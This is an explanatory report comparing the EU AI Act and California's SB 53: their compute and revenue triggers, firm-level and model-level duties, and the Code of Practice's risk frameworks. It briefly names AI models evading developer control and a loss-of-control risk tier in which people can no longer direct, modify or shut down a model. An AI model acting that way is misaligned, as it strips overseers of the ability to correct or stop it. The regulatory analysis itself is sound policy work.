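# Firm-level and model-level duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

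## Why two laws regulate both the developer and the model

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both place duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. SB 53 is much narrower and covers only the developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that take an exceptional amount of computing power to train.

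Both laws combine firm-level and model-level duties. A firm-level duty, such as keeping a plan for managing risk, applies to the developer's organisation or to all its covered models together. A model-level duty, such as publishing a report on a model, applies to each model separately. A few other duties apply only after an event, usually a serious incident.

Model-level duties alone would miss some dangers. For example, spies could steal a developer's secret training method and use it to build a powerful model for a hostile government. If the developer had tested and documented every model it released, it would have broken no rule. Firm-level security duties are meant for cases like this. But a law with only firm-level duties would also leave a gap. A developer could have a diligent risk committee, well-guarded servers and honest public statements, and still release a model that gives expert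 help with a biological weapon, because no rule required anyone to test that model.

The legislator also has to decide which companies the law covers. A law's trigger is the condition that brings a company under it. This can be a fact about a model, such as how much computing power went into it, or about the company, such as how much it earns or spends. Either kind of trigger can be combined with duties that apply to the model or to the company. For example, a legislature could require any company that has trained one very large model to secure its whole organisation. Much of the debate over whether to regulate firms or models has been about the trigger.

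### The case for regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that American statutes should regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. The paper appeared in July 2025, while California lawmakers were still working on SB 53. Ball was a policy researcher when he co-wrote it, before he joined the White House's science and technology office. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

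Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize the use of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed in training a model, which both the AI Act and SB 53 use to identify the models that matter. They do not object to proxies in general, which are common in law, but they think this one tracks danger badly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such models perform better when they get more computing power while answering, and a count of training operations leaves that out. The far smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California lawmakers had proposed that year. The training compute of these models is not public, so this cannot be confirmed.

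Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers often train on text generated by other models, and it is unclear whether the computing power used to generate that text should count. It is also unclear how to treat a failed training run that the developer restarts from an earlier point, or a model that continues to learn after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think each question has several workable answers, but they worry that different states might choose different ones and that developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. They do not favour a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities either, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

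Their second argument concerns the duties themselves. Rules about models do not cover the theft of algorithmic secrets or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. They may also miss a system of hundreds of small models running in parallel, each below the regulatory threshold. If a developer uses a powerful model in-house to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the staff and other software around it, which testing the model alone would not assess.

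They suggest annual spending as a trigger. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could count only spending on computing power. They expect such a trigger to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and a high enough figure would exempt start-ups. They compare AI with banking and medicines. American law regulates banks largely as entities, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug rules apply to each drug, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. They think a widely used AI model is closer to a bank's product, because its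 safety depends on continuous monitoring.

### Why model-based rules remain

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to give model-based rules less weight, not to abolish them. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, a small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, and their billion-dollar spending trigger would not cover that company. They concede that this is a serious gap and that they have no very good answer to it. California lawmakers acknowledged the same problem in the opening findings of the enacted law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and wrote that further legislation might be needed. The gap supports compute thresholds less than it first appears to, because a compute threshold would catch a little-known company that trains a very large model but would still miss a small company with a small but dangerous one.

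The better reason for keeping model-level duties is that much of the evidence about danger concerns particular models. A company-wide plan can describe how a developer will test for dangerous capabilities, but the results come only from testing a given model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, when arguing against rules on use, that dangerous properties can arise during training and that a model's users have little ability to detect them. Somebody therefore has to examine the model. A law with an entity-based trigger can require this too, and they allow for it, but the requirement is still a model-level duty. Businesses that build products on a model also need facts about it that a description of the developer's governance will not provide.

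Release is a convenient time to require those facts, but it is hard to define a new release because developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and surround them with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers instead disclose at regular intervals any new capabilities they have found in their models. Between these disclosures, developers would report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This approach removes the need to define a new model, but someone would still have to judge which decisions are major, and it may not be easier for a regulator to police.

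Another objection is that companies could avoid a spending trigger by dividing their research among several legal entities. This objection seems weak, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and there are so few frontier firms that an attempt to do this would be easy to notice.

The paper also describes mixed designs, such as a trigger that combines training compute with company spending, and calls a model-based trigger with firm-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 is close to this. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and many of those duties concern the company as a whole. The AI Act assigns its heaviest duties based on the model's characteristics. Its firm-wide risk plan comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that developers can use to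 show compliance.

### Where the two laws came from

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their uses and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The EU's legislators added one during negotiations. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

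California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing power to train. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If they failed, the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

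In his veto statement, Newsom called for rules based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This led to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify", which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain as a division of labour. The state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives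 incident reports.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first law on the safety of frontier AI in the United States, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure and has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft required annual audits by outside parties, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Lawmakers dropped this requirement from the final law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers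 and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the statute is certainly more developed on "trust" than on "verify". New York and Illinois have nonetheless adopted similar frameworks, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit to California's example.

### Systemic risk, catastrophic risk and the duties

The two laws aim at different harms. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets extra duties for the most advanced models, and these depend on the term "systemic risk", which means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model and pass it on. The definition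 does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage.

SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", and here there are figures. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

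- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The law also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

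A model that led thousands of employers to discriminate against job applicants could arguably pose a systemic risk under the EU AI Act, whose definition includes fundamental rights, but it would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 53's definition also links the firm to the model, because the risk must arise from what the developer does and the harm must come from an incident involving a frontier model. Only the law's whistleblower rules cover catastrophic risks from any "foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model of any size, so employees can also report such risks from smaller models.

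The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models") have additional duties. SB 53's counterpart to the provider is the frontier developer, a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, are large frontier developers.

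The table sorts the main duties. Its European entries draw on Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) and, for notification, on the European Commission's *Article 52*. "Code" marks commitments made only by signatories of the Code of Practice, and OES is California's Office of Emergency Services. Some placements are judgement calls. Cybersecurity, for example, is a duty about a model, but a provider will meet it largely through company-wide measures.

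| | AI Act: all providers of general-purpose models | AI Act: extra for systemic-risk models | SB 53: all frontier developers | SB 53: extra for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm-level** | Copyright policy; cooperation with authorities; authorised representative (providers outside the EU) | Safety and Security Framework (Code) | No false statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection; notice of whistleblower rights | Published frontier AI framework; annual review of the framework; summaries of internal-use risk to OES; no false statements about following the framework; anonymous reporting channel for staff |
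| **Model-level** | Technical documentation; information for downstream providers; summary of training content | Notification to the Commission; model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; cybersecurity; Model Report (Code) | Transparency report | Risk-assessment summaries in the transparency report |
| **Event-triggered** | None | Serious-incident reports | Critical-safety-incident reports; disclosure of imminent danger | Publication of material changes to the framework, with reasons |

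## What brings a developer or a model under each law

The AI Act's main threshold for training compute is 10^25 FLOP, which applies regardless of a developer's size or wealth. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a developer that passes it has the full set of duties only if its revenue is also above $500 million. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations and nearly eight months to perform 10^26.

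### The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. However, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less training compute than the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

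A general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the original presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties on general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

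A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers book computing power long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

### Rebuttal and designation

The provider can contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, usually because the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and strongly advises providers to add other details, such as the model's size and how they selected its training data. The argument gets harder to make the further the model is above 10^25 FLOP. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission regards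 them as a way to manage a systemic risk and not as evidence that the risk is absent.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP that was near the frontier at its release could have a stronger argument a few years later, when the leading models are far more capable.

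The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which include the model's size, its types of input and output, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people use it. The duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later.

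If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate that model too. The duties then apply from the date the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the provider.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission first has to find out that the model is unusually capable, and providers have no duty to notify it about models below the threshold.

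### Which operations count in the EU

According to recital 111 of the Act, the total covers all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the main training run, on a very large amount of data), fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, more selective set) and generating synthetic data (training data that another model produces). The European Commission has set this out in more detail. In the table, a model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher".

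| Providers must count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| The earlier training of any existing weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Training the teacher in distillation |
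| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers with a private teacher model and trains a student model on the best ten, the computing power used to generate all 100 counts towards the student's total, but the computing power used to train the teacher does not.

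This exclusion is open to challenge. If a developer trains a very large teacher only to distil it and never releases it, all of that computing power is intended to improve the student, so under the recital's wording it arguably belongs in the total. The Commission has said its list of exclusions may change as the technology does, and a court could also disagree with the Commission.

For many language models, a provider can estimate total training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02×10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider that honestly estimates 8×10^24 could have followed the guidelines even if the true figure was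 slightly above 10^25.

Compute used to train a model after its release still counts toward the threshold, because the Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as development of the same model. If a provider releases a model at 9×10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2×10^24, the model crosses the threshold and the provider has to notify the Commission.

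### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies modify models that others have built. The Act does not specify when this makes a company a provider, so the European Commission has proposed a test. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

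A company that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and takes on all the duties of one, including the duty to notify. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. Ordinary fine-tuning by a business customer is far too small to qualify.

The test works less well for models just under the threshold. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2×10^24. The resulting model took 1.1×10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the threshold, but the company added less than a third of the original compute, so the test does not make it a provider. The original developer's model never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the change to the model was significant.

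### SB 53's two thresholds

SB 53 has a simpler test, with no presumption to rebut and no power to designate models. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have taken more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute has no rule on synthetic data, failed runs or distillation.

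A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a frontier model, if it has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Some duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, can therefore apply before it releases the model. The law is less clear about a developer that plans a run of 2×10^26 operations and abandons it at 6×10^25, because the developer met the definition when it began but never produced a frontier model.

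The definition of a frontier developer also seems to leave out a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. The finished model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but the definition refers to the computing power that "the person" has used, and the small company used only a little. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's one-third test, so a company that makes very large changes to another developer's model, but stays below 10^26 operations itself, probably has no duties under it either.

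The $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. It counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The statute does not define "control". Revenue from any business counts, so a small AI laboratory inside a supermarket group would have to include the group's grocery sales.

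### Four invented firms

The table applies both laws to four invented firms. All four sell access to their models in the EU and California. Their revenue figures are for last year and include affiliates. We assume Firm D trained a model with 2×10^26 operations.

| Firm | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** $400 million revenue; a 3×10^26 model | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
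| **B:** $20 billion revenue; largest model 5×10^25 | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Not covered |
| **C:** $20 billion revenue; a 2×10^26 model and a 4×10^25 model distilled from it | Provider of two systemic-risk models | Large frontier developer; the distilled model is probably not a frontier model |
| **D:** almost no revenue, heavy funding; a 2×10^26 model | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Frontier developer, but not a large one |

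**Firm A** has the full set of European duties despite its modest revenue. Its model is 30 times over the European threshold, so it would be very unlikely to rebut the presumption. In California it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a framework, and the law's civil penalties do not apply to it. Its position in California could change even if its model stayed the same. If another company with revenue of $150 million bought firm A, their combined revenue would pass $500 million and firm A would become a large frontier developer. If its own revenue passed $500 million during 2027, it would become one at the start of 2028.

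**Firm B** earns fifty times as much as firm A but has no duties under SB 53, because it has never started to train a frontier model. State officials cannot bring it under the law, however capable its models are. It would become a large frontier developer under SB 53 if it began a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. Further training of its existing model could have the same effect, because SB 53 adds later training to the original run. The EU presumes that firm B's largest model has systemic risk, but firm B has a better chance than firm A of rebutting this if the leading models are well ahead of its own.

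**Firm C** is the hardest case. In the EU, the distilled model is over the threshold on its own computing power, so excluding the teacher's makes no difference. With the teacher's excluded, a student that took only 8×10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold unless the data the teacher generated for it took at least another 2×10^24. It is also unclear whether the student is a separate model. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life. A student with its own main training run looks like a new model, while one made by cutting down the teacher's weights looks more like a later version of the teacher, and the computing power behind those weights would count in any case.

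Whether SB 53 covers firm C's student model depends on two phrases. If distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher, the student's total is 2.4×10^26 operations and it is a frontier model. This reading is plausible if the developer built the student from the teacher's weights, but strained if it trained the student from scratch on the teacher's answers, because it then did not modify the teacher. SB 53 also requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and a regulator could argue that the student is such a version even if its own total is too low. The plainer reading is that the student took 4×10^25 operations and is not covered. If so, firm C could release its cheaper and perhaps more widely used model without a transparency report, though it would still be a large frontier developer with a framework for its larger model.

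**Firm D** could have raised $10 billion from investors and still have almost no revenue, because investment is not revenue in the ordinary sense. California would then give it the same light duties as firm A. An investor that controlled firm D would be an affiliate, so its revenue would count, but an investor with a small stake and no control would not be an affiliate. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, based on research spending, would probably cover firm D. In the EU, firm D's duties depend on placing the model on the market, not on its funding.

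### Capable models below the thresholds

Computing power is a useful test only as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that rapid advances in reinforcement learning and in the efficient use of computing power have already challenged the EU's method. They rely on earlier work for this and do not measure the effect, so their paper does not show how quickly the thresholds are going out of date.

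If better methods let developers match a model trained with 3×10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing power, the new model would take 3×10^25. It would not be a frontier model under California's law, but the EU would still presume that it has systemic risk. After another tenfold improvement, an equally capable model would take 3×10^24, and only designation by the Commission could bring it under the EU's systemic-risk rules. The lower European threshold therefore continues to cover models of a given capability for longer as methods improve, but it also covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

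Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's size, because developers can train a small model on a lot of data or a larger one on relatively little. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight fairly small models, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The largest used the least, 7.5×10^22 FLOP, while a model with about a quarter as many parameters used almost nine times as much. This does not undermine the threshold, since extra data also makes a model more capable.

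Hacker and colleagues object more fundamentally that a compute threshold is a poor guide to a model's place in society. A small model embedded in critical infrastructure could do widespread damage, while a very large one that few people use might do little. They also question why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. Annex XIII partly addresses these objections by letting the Commission consider how many people use a model, but the Commission must still find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 has no criterion based on a model's reach.

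### Specialised models and the case of ESM3

Both laws apply to general-purpose models, so a model that is dangerous in one field can fall outside them. ESM3, a protein model made by EvolutionaryScale, can take part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function and predict the rest. These predictions help researchers design vaccines and medicines. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could also help someone design a biological weapon, and that its provider should have systemic-risk duties but at present does not.

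The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intent to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. It focuses on the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its own service, which has safety filters. The paper is less persuasive about the size of the danger than about the law. It acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and it cites Peppin and colleagues, who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

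The legal obstacle to covering ESM3 is the definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission's rule of thumb requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. By language it appears to mean human language, and ESM3 produces proteins. The Commission also gives a model of "physical systems" as an example of one too narrow to qualify. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, but the Commission can use that annex only for models that are already general-purpose, so it does not bring in a model that handles only biology.

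Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07×10^24 FLOP, which would be above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. This figure is doubtful because they also report 771 billion training tokens, and for a model of 1.4 billion parameters the Commission's formula then gives only about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and for which the formula gives about 4.5×10^23 FLOP. If so, the downloadable version fails the rule of thumb on computing power as well as on language. Either way, all versions are well below 10^25 FLOP.

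As a quick remedy, they suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly enough to include a model that performs many tasks within biology, and then designate ESM3. They would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well, which it can do alone. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose would be a more durable solution, but would take much longer. Under the existing guidelines, a model that fails the rule of thumb can still qualify as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The Commission would have to explain why designing proteins, predicting their structure and labelling their functions are a "wide range of distinct tasks" rather than one specialised job. It could make that argument, but a provider would have good grounds to contest it.

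SB 53 would not cover ESM3 either. Its training took far less than 10^26 operations, and a protein model may not count as "designed for generality of output" regardless of how much computing power it takes. This exclusion fits poorly with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which begins with help in making biological and other weapons.

### Sparing small firms and updating the thresholds

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that no simple test will be perfect and that training compute is a practical one. The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers can also make this estimate before training, when most capability tests cannot be run.

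The thresholds also keep most small firms outside the rules. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the frontier of AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A State Assembly committee analysis likewise described the law as aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. The EU has no revenue test and relies on the cost of computing power to keep small firms out. That protection is already incomplete, as Firm A shows, and will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

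Both laws allow for updates, but the EU can make them more easily. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks. Under a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. If efficient training means that computing power no longer predicts capability, the Commission will have a clear legal reason to act. The guidelines are even easier to change. The Commission altered its figure for general-purpose models after a one-month public consultation.

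In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. These aims conflict. A test of a model's capabilities would follow the frontier more closely than a count of operations, but a developer could not apply it in advance. A count of operations is simple, but outsiders can rarely check it because developers often keep the figure secret.

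The review could deal with firm D. The department has to consider whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, and a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors is well-resourced whatever its revenue. The department could therefore recommend a test based on funding or spending. It could also recommend a lower compute threshold, which might bring in firm B, or a rule on distillation for firm C. The review is less likely to address specialised models such as ESM3, because "foundation model" is not among the definitions the department has to review.

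Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The state's recent proposals have mostly concerned other questions. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, including mandatory testing by independent auditors and a power to order the emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If lawmakers attach such measures to the existing definitions, the thresholds will determine who is subject to audits and shutdown orders as well as who has to publish documents.

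## How the EU ties a provider's framework to notices and reports on each model

The AI Act sets systemic-risk duties for each model, and only the voluntary Code of Practice calls for a company-wide safety plan. A company that signs the Code writes a "Safety and Security Framework" (here called the EU Framework), which sets out in advance how much risk it will accept. It then writes a Model Report for each model, explaining why that model's risks are acceptable. The company sends both documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

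### What the Act itself requires

The notice a provider sends the Commission within two weeks must include the information needed to show that its model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's copy of Article 52, the Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

Article 55 then adds four duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

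- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

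The provider owes these duties, but only a model can trigger them, and a company with three systemic-risk models owes them for each one.

Article 55 does not set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable or specify who in the company should decide whether to release a model. The Code supplies most of this detail.

### The status of the Code and its signatories

The relevant part is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency and copyright, which are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply.

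Signing the Code does not prove that a provider complies with the Act. The French law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act*, describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of compliance, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, signatories benefit from knowing what the Commission will look for, because it focuses its supervision of them on whether they follow the Code.

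According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company that withdraws still has all its duties under the Act. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and, if the text changes, invite signatories to sign the new version.

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. This chapter is optional for providers with no plans to train a systemic-risk model, and several of the 21 are small firms that may never train one, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the chapter covers. The Commission's explainer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives a better indication,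 stating that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list. According to UGGC Avocats, it announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not adopt the Code. A year later, Meta announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) that it would sign a different code under the AI Act, which covers labelling AI-generated content, not systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

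Signatories also meet the AI Office in a taskforce that tries to ensure they apply the Code consistently. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with the Safety and Security chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### What a non-signatory must show

A provider that does not sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code.

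For example, a provider that has not signed the Code might test in detail for biological and cyber risks but not for large-scale manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess. A gap analysis would reveal this, and the provider would then have to explain how else it deals with manipulation or why it does not need to.

The Code is therefore likely to influence the safety practices of companies that refuse to sign it, but its deadlines and document formats do not bind them. They do not have to write an EU Framework within a set number of weeks or update a Model Report every six months. The Commission warns that it may send them more requests for information and model access, because it will know less about how they comply. It also expects to need more detail from them about changes to their models.

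### What the EU Framework contains

The EU Framework is the main firm-level document. It describes how the company assesses and reduces the systemic risks of all the models it is developing, selling or using. Samwald and colleagues require it to include:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run quick tests, such as after a certain amount of training;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable;
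- the safeguards that the company expects to need as its models become more dangerous;
- a forecast of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now;
- any process by which governments or other outsiders can influence decisions to proceed with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document.

A company can build its EU Framework on an existing safety policy. OpenAI (2026) did this with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026 to address both the Code and California's law. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The older framework also covers internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, so a reader needs both documents to know everything OpenAI has promised.

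#### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

The Code uses "systemic risk tiers" to make the company's decisions more predictable. A tier is a level of risk that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the company must therefore add a higher one.

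Companies must define tiers for four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack or makes an attack more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
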